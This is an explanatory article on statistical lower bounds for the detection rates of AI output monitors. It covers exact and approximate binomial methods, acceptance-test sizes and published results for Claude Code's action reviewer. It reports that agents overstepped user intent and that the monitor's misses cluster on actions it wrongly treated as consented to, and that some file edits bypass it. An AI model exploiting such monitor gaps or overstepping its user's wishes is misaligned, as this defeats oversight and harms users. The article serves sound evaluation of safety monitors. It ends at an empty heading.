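# Lower confidence bounds on the detection rates of classifiers that screen AI outputs

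## What does it mean to say that a monitor catches at least 95% of harmful outputs with 95% confidence?

A lower confidence bound on a detection rate is a cautious estimate, based on a test, of how often a classifier catches the harmful things an AI system produces. Companies that run large language models place these classifiers, or monitors, between the model and the people or computers it acts on. A monitor screens the model's outputs or actions and flags those it scores as harmful. Before relying on a monitor, a developer can run it on outputs already known to be harmful and count how many it flags. The result may be reported as "at least 95%, with 95% confidence". The first percentage is a share of harmful outputs, and the second describes how reliable the method of calculation is over many repeated tests.

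### How a monitor works and how it errs

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to make a toxic gas, and the assistant begins to answer. The monitor gives the answer a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold set by the operator, say 0.8, the monitor flags the answer and it is withheld from the user. Many systems also send uncertain cases for a further check. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use two thresholds to screen user prompts to Google's Gemini models. Prompts with low scores pass, those with high scores are flagged, and those in between go to a larger language model for a decision. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available safety classifier, mentions human review as another option for doubtful cases.

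Monitors differ mainly in what they read. A text classifier is a language model trained to score text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting weapons information from its Claude models. A probe is a much smaller model that reads internal activations, the numbers a language model already computes as it processes text, so it needs very little extra compute. A reviewer model reads the transcript of an agent (an AI system that runs commands and edits files by itself) and allows or blocks each action. Some monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines this approach.

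Whatever it reads, a monitor can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Monitor flags the output | Monitor lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Output is harmful | hit | miss |
| Output is harmless | false alarm | correct pass |

The detection rate is the probability that the monitor flags a harmful output drawn from a stated population. In other fields it is also called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the monitor flags a harmless output, also drawn from a stated population.

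The detection rate is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor flags, which is easy to confuse with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a monitor with a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% screens 10,000 agent actions, 10 of them harmful, it will raise about 8 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so most of its alarms will be wrong even though it catches most of the harmful actions.

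Those two rates come from a real monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer model that checks the riskier actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, before they run. A fast first filter, tuned to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions and stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic then added a slower check on everything the filter had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. A detection rate therefore applies to a specific combination of monitor, threshold and follow-up checks, and the first filter's rate would overstate how many dangerous actions the full system catches.

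How early a monitor stops a harmful answer also matters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) examined a monitor that rescored each answer as it appeared and cut it off where the score first passed the threshold. The paper concludes that most blocks came early enough, but a grading model still classified 117 of the cut-off answers as harmful. A test on complete answers would have counted all 117 as caught.

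### From an observed rate to a lower bound

A monitor that flags 19 of 20 harmful outputs and one that flags 950 of 1,000 both have an observed detection rate of 95%, but the smaller test is much weaker evidence of the true rate. A monitor with a true detection rate of only 85% would flag at least 19 of 20 by chance in roughly one test in six, but would almost never flag at least 950 of 1,000. The same problem arises in medicine. EQUATOR Network's *24. Estimates of accuracy*, a guide to reporting studies of diagnostic tests, warns that a study gives only an estimate of a test's true sensitivity, and that the estimate gets less precise as the number of participants falls.

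A lower confidence bound is calculated from test results by a method that overestimates the true detection rate in at most a set share of repeated tests. At a confidence level of 95%, that share is 5%. Catching 19 of 20 harmful outputs then supports a lower bound of 78.4%, because a monitor with a true rate of exactly 78.4% would catch 19 or more in 5% of tests, and a worse monitor would do so less often. Catching 950 of 1,000 supports a lower bound of 93.7%. Neither result is enough to claim "at least 95%". That claim requires an observed rate above 95%, by a margin that shrinks as the test grows.

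The same calculation leads to a different conclusion about Anthropic's results. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, and a 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) added a study with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the monitor blocked 937.

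| Test of the Claude Code monitor | Caught | Observed detection rate | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overstepping actions | about 43 of 52 | 83% | about 72% |
| Synthetic data leaks | about 943 of 1,000 | 94.3% | 92.9% |
| Dangerous commands in the tester study | 937 of 1,053 | 89.0% | 87.3% |

Anthropic published no lower bounds. The bounds in the table come from applying the exact Clopper-Pearson method to the counts. In the first two rows, the counts are the whole numbers that best match the published rates. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives the first filter's 6.6%, so some of the rates may be averages over several runs, and the counts may be slightly off. Still, the real actions are the most relevant of the three sets, and they show by far the widest gap between the observed detection rate and its lower bound.

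A lower bound suits a safety test because a monitor that catches less than claimed lets through harmful outputs the operator was counting on it to stop, whereas one that catches more than claimed harms nobody. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives a parallel from medicine, where whether a new drug is at least as good as the standard one is a one-sided question that calls for a one-sided calculation.

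Published intervals usually have two ends. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (2024) notes that statisticians commonly get a one-sided 95% bound by taking one end of a two-sided 90% interval, which leaves 5% outside each end. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example in which 4 of 20 sampled items are defective and the 90% interval for the true proportion of defects is about 7% to 40%. If the defects were harmful outputs that a monitor missed, the monitor would have caught 16 of 20, or 80%, and the 95% lower bound on its detection rate would be about 60%.

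An acceptance test uses the lower bound to decide whether people may rely on the monitor. Its pass rule sets a confidence level and a required rate, which is the detection rate that the lower bound must reach. The rule has to be fixed in advance, because a tester who chooses the required rate after seeing the bound can pass any monitor. Factories have long asked the same question about their products, which NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* states as whether the proportion of defective items is within prescribed limits.

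With a required rate of 95% and a confidence level of 95%, the rule guarantees that any monitor with a true detection rate below 95% will pass in at most 5% of tests. Scholz (2007) derives the exact one-sided bounds and shows that their smallest probability of being correct, over all possible true rates, equals the stated confidence level.

### Three common misreadings

The probability that a passing monitor really catches at least 95% of harmful outputs depends on how good the candidate monitors were to begin with, so the 95% confidence level alone does not determine it. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates, all with a true detection rate of 94.9%. On average, at most five will pass, and every one that does will be below the required rate. If all 100 had a true rate of 99% instead, every monitor that passed would meet the requirement. Greenland and colleagues explain that calculating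 this kind of probability requires a prior distribution, an explicit assumption about which true rates were plausible before the test.

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the mistake to confusing what is known before seeing the data with what is known afterwards. Before the test, the method has at least a 95% chance of producing a bound that does not exceed the true rate, but once the test is done, the resulting bound is either correct or too high. Lee (2026) disputes this strict reading in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, arguing that the theory permits more probability statements about a single interval than textbooks do. Lee may well be right about the theory, but the developer with 100 inadequate monitors would still need to know something about the candidates.

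The error is very common among people with statistical training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret statistical results. In one study, more than 550 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Other researchers have criticised the wording of that questionnaire, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But later studies with different questions also found high error rates, which experience did not reliably reduce.

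The bound applies to an average over a population of outputs, so it is also a mistake to read it as a forecast for the next output. The misses may be concentrated in one type of case. Anthropic found that in most of the cases the Claude Code monitor missed, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The next action of that type may have a far higher chance than 17% of getting through, while a crude attempt to delete a database may have a far lower one.

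The bound also does not predict the score in the next test. Greenland and colleagues calculate that, under ideal conditions, a 95% interval from one study has only an 83% chance of containing the estimate from a second study of the same size. Even a monitor that catches 95% of harmful outputs has about a 64% chance of missing at least one of the next 20.

People also tend to apply the figure to outputs that the test never sampled. The same Claude Code monitor missed 17% of one set of dangerous actions and 5.7% of another, so it has no single detection rate. Kramár and colleagues accordingly keep five separate miss rates for their probes, including one for long prompts and one for known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). In its 2026 post, Anthropic reports a 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks from the testing firm Apollo Research and warns readers not to take it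 as the rate on real traffic. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the Claude Code monitor on 253 actions from deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above the one Anthropic had reported, partly because some file edits never reach the monitor.

### What the calculation assumes

*Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* suggests that if the assumptions behind a confidence interval fail, it might be more accurate to call it simply an "interval". A monitor that catches 950 of 1,000 harmful outputs has a calculated lower bound of 93.7% whether or not the assumptions hold, so the calculation can't reveal a failure. A lower bound on a monitor's detection rate depends on four assumptions.

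- The monitor and its alarm threshold stay fixed, during the test and afterwards. A bound for one version does not carry over to a retrained one.
- The labels are correct. Every case that the tester counts as harmful really is harmful, which can be a matter of judgement when the harm depends on what a user meant to allow.
- The cases are independent. A test item is an independent case if its result tells nothing about another item's result once the true rate is known. A thousand variations on a few templates may carry no more information than a few dozen separate cases.
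- The test population matches use. The cases are a random sample from the harmful outputs that the monitor will meet once it is running, including those that people or models produce after they have adapted to it. Anthropic drew its 52 real actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed had no chance of entering the sample.

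## How is the lower bound calculated?

Suppose a monitor flags 190 of 200 independent harmful outputs, an observed detection rate of 95%. To find the lower bound, the tester tries progressively lower detection rates and calculates the probability that a monitor with each rate would flag 190 or more of the 200. The lower bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%.

### The exact bound

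If the cases are independent and the monitor's true detection rate is p, the number of hits X among n cases follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. Adding up these probabilities for k from 190 to 200 gives the chance of a result this good or better.

| Candidate true rate | Chance of flagging at least 190 of 200 |
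|---|---|
| 95% | 58.3% |
| 92% | 6.9% |
| 91.67% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 0.8% |

The lower bound is therefore 91.67%. Reporting it as 91.6% is safer than rounding up to 91.7%, which would claim slightly more than the test supports.

In general, the bound L for x hits in n cases is the rate that solves

P(X ≥ x, if the true rate is L) = α

where α is one minus the confidence level, so 0.05 for 95% confidence. If the monitor flags nothing, L is zero. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes it as the inversion of a one-sided binomial test. A significance test asks whether a result would be too surprising if one particular rate were true. Inverting it means running the test on every possible rate and keeping those that survive, and L is the lowest of them.

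Nobody has to search for L by hand, because it is also a quantile of a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

L = B(α; x, n − x + 1)

B(α; a, b) is the value that a Beta(a, b) variable falls below with probability α. The two forms agree because n trials with hit probability p can be simulated by drawing n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting each number below p as a hit. There are at least x hits exactly when the x-th smallest number is below p, and that number has a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution. In Python's SciPy library, beta.ppf(0.05, 190, 11) returns 0.9167, which matches the table.

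Much software prints the two-sided interval, which puts half of α at each end. For 190 detections out of 200, the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval is 91.0%, which is a 97.5% lower bound. The 95% lower bound is the lower end of the two-sided 90% interval.

### Why the bound is too high in at most 5% of tests

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, gives a short proof. In it, p is the fixed true rate and L(x) is the lower bound calculated from x hits.

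1. For any x of at least 1, the chance of x or more hits rises steadily as the true rate rises, and it equals α when the rate is L(x). So L(x) is above p exactly when the chance of x or more hits, at the true rate p, is below α.
2. Larger values of x are harder to reach. There is therefore a smallest count, x\*, that the monitor reaches or exceeds with probability below α. The bound is too high exactly when the monitor scores x\* or more.
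3. By the choice of x\*, this happens with probability below α. If no count is that unlikely, as in a very small test, the bound cannot be too high at all.

The argument uses no approximation, so it holds for every test size and every true rate. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) uses "exact" in this sense and recommends an extension of the method for results with values between a hit and a miss.

*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out that the "exact" method uses the exact binomial distribution, but its coverage (the share of tests in which the interval or bound is correct) does not exactly equal the confidence level. For example, suppose a monitor with a true detection rate of 95% is tested on 200 cases. It flags 196 or more with probability 2.6%, and 195 or more with probability 6.2%. No cutoff gives a probability of exactly 5%,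 so x\* is 196 and the bound is too high in only 2.6% of tests.

### When the monitor misses nothing

With n hits in n cases, the only result "this good or better" is another perfect score, which has probability p^n. Setting L^n equal to α gives

L = α^(1/n)

This is the largest lower bound that a test of n cases can support, and it is always below 100%.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking logarithms of L^n = 0.05 gives n · ln(L) = −2.996, so L is e^(−2.996/n). Since e^(−y) is close to 1 − y when y is small, rounding 2.996 to 3 gives L ≈ 1 − 3/n. So if a monitor misses none of n harmful outputs, its true miss rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

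| Cases, none missed | Exact lower bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% | 70.0% |
| 29 | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| 59 | 95.05% | 94.9% |
| 299 | 99.003% | 98.997% |
| 2,995 | 99.90003% | 99.8998% |

The last four test sizes are the smallest for which the exact method gives lower bounds of at least 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9%. The rule of three always gives a slightly lower bound than the exact method, so it needs 30, 60, 300 and 3,000 cases to reach those levels. At 99% confidence, the rule uses 4.6 instead of 3.

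Adding another nine to the claimed rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as many cases, all of them caught. In a small test, a single miss lowers the bound substantially. Catching 58 of 59 cases supports a lower bound of only 92.2%.

The zero-miss formula also has a two-sided version, which is easy to use by mistake. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval to bound the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The paper calculates both an upper and a lower limit, so its formula for a perfect run is (α/2)^(1/n). With that version, 59 cases without a miss give a lower bound of 93.9%, and 72 are needed to reach 95%.

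### Approximate formulas near 100%

Solving the binomial equation was tedious before computers, so statisticians developed formulas that approximate the binomial distribution with the normal distribution, or bell curve. These formulas are still common. In them, p̂ is the observed rate x/n, and z is 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 5%.

The Wald method takes the observed rate and subtracts z standard errors:

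L = p̂ − z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Thulin notes that virtually every introductory statistics course teaches the Wald interval. It is unreliable near 100% because its standard error is estimated from the observed misses. If there are none, the estimated error is zero and the lower bound is 100%, even after one case. The bound is also too high with one miss. For 58 hits in 59 cases, the Wald bound is 95.5%, while the exact bound is 92.2%. If monitors pass when their Wald bound is at least 95%, a monitor with a true rate of 95% would pass a 59-case test about one time in five.

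Edwin Wilson's method of 1927 corrects the standard error. Instead of working it out at the observed rate, Wilson works it out at each candidate rate, and the bound is the lower solution of a quadratic equation:

L = (x + z²/2 − z · √(n · p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

The Agresti-Coull method is a simplification. It adds z²/2 imaginary hits and as many imaginary misses to the data, about 1.35 of each at this confidence level, and then applies the Wald formula. (The well-known advice to "add two successes and two failures" comes from two-sided 95% intervals, where z is 1.96.)

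The Jeffreys bound comes from Bayesian statistics, but statisticians often use it as an approximate confidence bound. It is the beta quantile B(α; x + ½, n − x + ½), as if the tester had started with half a hit and half a miss. A related bound uses one hit and one miss instead, which amounts to assuming beforehand that every detection rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible (a uniform prior).

The methods give similar bounds when there are ten misses but very different bounds when there are none. The next table applies each formula at 95% confidence. Its last two columns give the size of the smallest test that yields a bound of at least 95% when there are no misses, and the chance that a monitor with a true detection rate of 95% would complete a test of that size without a miss.

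| Method | Bound for 190 of 200 | Bound for 52 of 52 | Clean cases needed for 95% | Chance that a 95% monitor passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 92.5% | 100% | 1 | 95% |
| Jeffreys | 92.0% | 96.4% | 38 | 14.2% |
| Wilson | 91.8% | 95.1% | 52 | 6.9% |
| Uniform prior | 91.7% | 94.5% | 58 | 5.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 91.7% | 94.4% | 59 | 4.8% |
| Agresti-Coull | 91.7% | 94.1% | 63 | 3.9% |

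The Wilson formula requires 52 cases and the exact method 59 because the Wilson bound is slightly higher for the same test. With no misses, the Wilson bound is n/(n + z²), where z² is 2.71, so it lies about 2.71/n below 100%. The exact bound lies about 3.00/n below. If a developer tests on 52 cases and uses Wilson, a monitor with a true rate of 95% passes 6.9% of the time (0.95^52), though the stated confidence level allows only 5%. Larger tests don't remove the excess. For a required rate of 99.9%, the Wilson formula requires 2,703 cases with no misses and the exact method 2,995, and a monitor with a true rate of 99.9% still passes 6.7% of the time under Wilson.

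Which method needs fewer cases depends on the confidence level. At 97.5% confidence, z² is 3.84 and the exact method's constant is 3.69, so the order reverses. Wilson needs 73 cases with no misses for the lower bound to reach 95%, and the exact method needs 72. A two-sided 95% interval has a 97.5% bound at each end, so Wilson can look safe in a study of such intervals and still give too high a lower bound in a one-sided test at 95%.

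One-sided bounds are also harder to approximate in general. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) attributes this to the skewness of the observed rate's distribution. When the true rate is 95%, the observed rate can fall far below it but can exceed it by at most five percentage points, and a symmetric bell curve doesn't reproduce that. In a two-sided interval, a shortage of errors at one end can offset an excess at the other. Thulin excludes the one-sided Wald and Wilson bounds from his comparison because of their "very poor performance", citing earlier work by the statistician Tony Cai.

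Some developers of AI systems do use the Wilson bound to decide whether a system passes. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a medical agent that may submit its more certain diagnoses without a doctor's review. The agent passes only if the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound on the share of those diagnoses that are correct reaches 95%. For their two acute-care datasets, they calibrated on 300 cases and let the agent skip review on the most certain half, so the bound was calculated from about 150 cases.

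For 150 cases, the Wilson bound stays above 95% with up to three errors. The exact bound for three errors is 94.9%, so an exact rule would allow only two. An agent that is right exactly 95% of the time would pass the Wilson rule with probability 5.5% and the exact rule with probability 1.8%. The Wilson figure is slightly above the permitted 5%, but the exact figure is only about a third of that limit, which is why many statisticians consider exact methods too conservative.

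Qiu and colleagues repeated their procedure on 200 random splits of each dataset. At most 3.5% of the splits passed calibration and then fell short of 95% on the remaining cases. This is reassuring about the protocol as a whole, but it is a limited test of the Wilson formula where it is weakest, because most configurations that passed were well above 95%. When they lowered the confidence level to about 84% on a set of liver cancer records with the radiologists' conclusions removed, the share of splits that passed and then fell short rose from 1.5% to 22.5%.

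### A simulation with text classifiers

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) contains the most relevant comparison of the methods. Anglin focuses on social scientists who use language models to label text and then report recall (the detection rate). In an informal search of psychology articles of this kind, fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

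Anglin simulated classifiers with known true rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, tested them on samples of 10 to 250 cases, and counted how often each method's two-sided 95% interval contained the true rate. Sample size here means the number of cases used to calculate the metric. Recall uses only the positive cases, so a test set of 2,000 texts with 300 positives gives a sample of 300. A monitor's detection rate is likewise calculated only from harmful outputs, so adding thousands of harmless ones does not tighten the bound.

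| Method | Coverage found in the simulation (target 95%) |
|---|---|
| Wald | 66% with 20 cases and 40.1% with 10, at a true rate of 95% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 66% with 20 cases and 38.1% with 10, at a true rate of 95% |
| Wilson | lowest value 89%, with 11 cases and a true rate of 95% |
| Agresti-Coull | never below 92.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 95% or more, almost without exception |

With ten cases and a true rate of 95%, the Wald interval has coverage of 40.1%. A classifier with that rate gets all ten cases right 59.9% of the time (0.95^10), and each perfect sample produces the interval "100% to 100%", which excludes the true rate.

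The bootstrap fails for the same reason. It estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the cases already tested, so if those contain no misses, the new samples won't either. Anglin found that when the basic bootstrap interval was wrong, its lower end was usually above the true rate, which is dangerous in a safety test because it overstates how much the classifier detects. Adding one artificial hit and one artificial miss before resampling brought coverage back to about 95% or higher. This fix is mainly useful for measures such as F1, an average of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct), because F1 is not a simple proportion and so has no binomial formula.

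Anglin recommends Agresti-Coull as a default and calls Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reasonable alternatives. I would not rely too heavily on that ranking for an acceptance test.

The simulation tested two-sided intervals, which count errors at both ends. Wilson's worst result, for example, comes from samples with two or more misses out of 11, where the upper end of the interval falls just below 95%. That error would not have led anyone to accept a bad monitor. However, the simulation did not test one-sided 95% bounds, where Wilson's lower bound is too high, or true rates above 95%.

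### Bayesian bounds and the choice of prior

A Bayesian bound gives the probability that the monitor's true rate is above a given value, but it requires a prior distribution. The calculation is simple with a beta prior. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the rate's posterior distribution after x hits in n cases is Beta(x + a, n − x + b), and the 95% lower bound is its 5% quantile. As Thulin notes, a and b act like extra hits and misses added to the data.

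*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* shows that the exact (Clopper-Pearson) lower bound is also the Bayesian bound under a Beta(0, 1) prior, which adds one miss and no hits to the data. This prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, and it strongly favours low detection rates. The Jeffreys prior adds half a miss and half a hit, so it is less pessimistic.

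Half a miss from the prior changes the bound little when the test has ten real misses, but a lot when it has none. For 190 hits in 200 cases, the exact, uniform-prior and Jeffreys bounds all lie between 91.7% and 92.0%. For 20 hits in 20 cases, they are 86.1%, 86.7% and 91.0%. Good monitors produce few misses, so the prior has the most influence when testing them.

A prior based on experience can matter even more. Suppose a developer's monitors come in two kinds, good ones with a true rate of 99% and inadequate ones with a true rate of 94%, and that a new monitor catches 59 out of 59. A good monitor does this 55% of the time and an inadequate one 2.6% of the time. If half of the developer's monitors are good, the probability that this one is good is about 96%. If only one in ten is good, the probability is about 70%. The exact lower bound is 95.05% in both cases.

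Ignoring such a track record seems wasteful where one exists, but the exact bound has the advantage that nobody has to agree on a prior. This matters because an acceptance test often has to persuade someone other than the developer, and the developer has an obvious interest in an optimistic prior.

### Is the exact bound too conservative?

Exact bounds are commonly criticized as more conservative than their stated confidence level. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) observes that the Clopper-Pearson method's coverage is above the stated level for almost all true rates, and noticeably so in modest samples. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) also finds coverage far above the stated level and argues for Bayesian intervals instead. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a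 Binomial Proportion*, recommend Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for small samples and Agresti-Coull intervals for larger ones. Lyles, Weiss and Waller (2019), in *Calibrated Bayesian Credible Intervals for Binomial Proportions*, see drawbacks in both the Wald and the exact interval and propose an intermediate one.

The complaint stems from a disagreement about what a confidence level should mean. Defenders of the exact method want at least 95% coverage at every possible true rate. Its critics accept 95% on average over the possible rates, and they point out that coverage tends to fall furthest when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%, a range in which few researchers work.

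That reply is much weaker for monitors, whose developers hope for detection rates close to 100%. Thulin calculated the lowest coverage of several two-sided 95% intervals for 250 cases, across true rates from 1% to 99%. The lowest coverage was about 88% for the Jeffreys interval, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti-Coull. Even with 2,000 cases, neither Jeffreys nor Wilson had coverage above 94% at every true rate in that range.

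The exact bound is also only slightly more cautious than the Jeffreys bound. Thulin shows that, for n cases, the one-sided exact bound lies about 1/(2n) further from the true rate on average, which is a quarter of a percentage point with 200 cases. A tester can't easily get the same guarantee with fewer cases by making an approximate method stricter until its coverage never falls short. In Thulin's example, the adjusted Jeffreys method needs 186 more cases than Clopper-Pearson to produce an interval four percentage points wide around a true rate of 50%.

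Some of the waste comes from awkward test sizes. When the required rate is 95%, the exact rule allows no misses in a test of either 59 or 92 cases. A monitor with a true rate of 95% passes the 59-case test 4.8% of the time, close to the permitted 5%, but passes the 92-case test only 0.9% of the time. With 93 cases, the rule allows one miss and the same monitor passes 5.0% of the time, so a tester can avoid nearly all of this waste by choosing the test size carefully.

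Thulin also raises an objection to the exact method. When the binomial model is only an approximation, the guarantee of minimum coverage is approximate too. He thinks real data often do fit the model. However, a set of harmful outputs may contain near-copies of the same attack, which could be a bigger problem than the gap between 4.8% and 6.9%. This is a reason to check the cases carefully, but not a reason to prefer Wilson, because a formula that is too generous with independent cases will not become safer with related ones.

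## How large must the test be, and when does the monitor pass?

An acceptance test uses the lower bound to decide whether a monitor passes. By chance, it can pass a bad monitor or fail a good one. Inspectors who sample factory goods call the probability of the first error the consumer's risk and the probability of the second the producer's risk. The confidence level limits only the consumer's risk. The producer's risk depends on the size of the test, and in a small test it can be well over half.

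### The pass rule

A monitor passes if its exact lower bound is at or above the required rate. Each extra miss lowers the bound, so for a given number of cases the rule comes down to a maximum number of misses. If r is the required rate and n the number of cases, the rule allows c misses, where c is the largest number for which

C(n, 0) · r^n + C(n, 1) · (1 − r) · r^(n − 1) + … + C(n, c) · (1 − r)^c · r^(n − c) ≤ 0.05

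The left side is the chance that a monitor with a true detection rate of exactly r has c misses or fewer and therefore passes. This chance is at most 5% for every n, and it is smaller for a monitor with a true rate below r.

A larger test does not push this chance towards zero. If the required rate is 95%, a monitor whose true rate is exactly 95% passes a 59-case test 4.8% of the time and a 1,000-case test about 4% of the time. A larger test does allow some misses. To pass, a monitor must detect every case in a 59-case test, but only 97.8% of the cases in a 181-case test and 96.2% in a 1,000-case test.

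### Test sizes

The next table shows how many harmful outputs a test must include, at minimum, for a monitor with a given number of misses to pass at 95% confidence.

| Required rate | 0 misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 3 misses | 4 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 | 89 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 | 181 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 | 913 |

*SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies image-restoration software for industrial inspection, gives the same test sizes as the 90% and 95% rows for up to three misses. In the 95% row, allowing the first miss adds 34 cases to the test, and allowing the fourth adds 28. The number added keeps falling towards 20, because a monitor with a 95% detection rate misses one case in 20 on average.

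The first column gives the smallest test size possible for any valid test in which fewer misses never count against the monitor. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser-based object detection, shows why. A monitor with a detection rate just below 95% gets through 58 cases without a miss about 5.1% of the time, so any method that passes monitors for a perfect 58 would pass this one more often than the 5% limit allows. The minimum is ln(0.05)/ln(r), rounded up, where r is the required detection rate.

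Finding enough harmful outputs can be harder than running the monitor on them. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners that read the transcripts of AI agents and flag faulty test tasks. They calculated that about 100 confirmed faults would give a lower bound near 78% for a scanner with a true detection rate of 85%. If one transcript in ten contains a fault, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to collect that many. The team oversampled transcripts that the scanners had flagged and still struggled to reach 100. They estimated one scanner's detection rate at 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

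### How often a good monitor passes

The operating characteristic of a test is the monitor's chance of passing at each possible true detection rate. The table shows it for six tests with a required rate of 95%.

| Cases and misses allowed | True rate 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59, none | 5% | 17% | 30% | 55% |
| 93, one | 5% | 23% | 44% | 76% |
| 124, two | 5% | 28% | 55% | 87% |
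| 153, three | 5% | 32% | 63% | 93% |
| 181, four | 5% | 37% | 70% | 96% |
| 1,000, 38 | 4% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

All six tests protect equally well against passing a monitor with a true detection rate of 95%, but they differ widely in how often they fail better monitors. The 59-case test is popular because it needs the fewest cases, but it fails a monitor with a true rate of 98% about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% for the 181-case test.

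Passing a larger test is also better evidence that a monitor has a high detection rate. Suppose half of a developer's candidate monitors have a true detection rate of 98% and half have 95%. The 98% monitors make up about 86% of those that pass the 59-case test and about 93% of those that pass the 181-case test.

Awkward test sizes also make good monitors less likely to pass. A monitor that detects 98% of harmful outputs passes a 92-case test only 16% of the time, about half as often as it passes a 59-case test, but adding one more case to the 92 raises the figure to 44%. A developer who has collected 92 harmful outputs should find one more, or decide before the test to use a random 59 of them.

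To choose a test size, the developer has to guess the monitor's true detection rate. If the guess is 98% and the required rate is 95%, a test of 234 cases with six allowed misses gives the monitor an 81% chance of passing. If the guess is 99%, a test of only 124 cases with two allowed misses gives it an 87% chance.

The required test size rises steeply as the classifier's true detection rate approaches the required rate. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) calculates this size for a classifier that sorts written descriptions of symptoms by urgency. To pass, the lower end of an exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for the classifier's recall on critical cases had to be at least 91%, and the test had to be large enough to give the classifier at least an 80% chance of passing.

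| True recall | Distance above the required 91% | Critical cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 6 points | 145 |
| 95% | 4 points | 365 |
| 93% | 2 points | 1,535 |

A one-sided 95% bound would need somewhat fewer cases. Bayizere also required the 80% chance of passing to hold for the next nine sample sizes, to avoid choosing a size where the chance is briefly higher because the rule has just allowed another miss. Halving the distance between the monitor's true detection rate and the required rate roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Improving the monitor's detection rate by two percentage points may well be cheaper than collecting the 1,170 extra cases that separate the last two rows.

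### A failed test may only mean too few cases

A monitor that catches 58 of 59 harmful outputs fails the test, but that result is no evidence that its true detection rate is below 95%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents after each change, handles such cases by allowing three verdicts. A system passes if the whole confidence interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

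Bhardwaj uses Wilson intervals. With exact 95% bounds in both directions, a 59-case test of a monitor that should reach 95% works out as follows:

- With no misses, the monitor passes.
- With one to six misses, the result is inconclusive.
- With seven or more misses, the monitor fails.

Nobody should rely on the monitor after an inconclusive result or a failure. Seven misses are a reason to repair it, while one miss is more a reason to test it further, which has to be done under separate rules.

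### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

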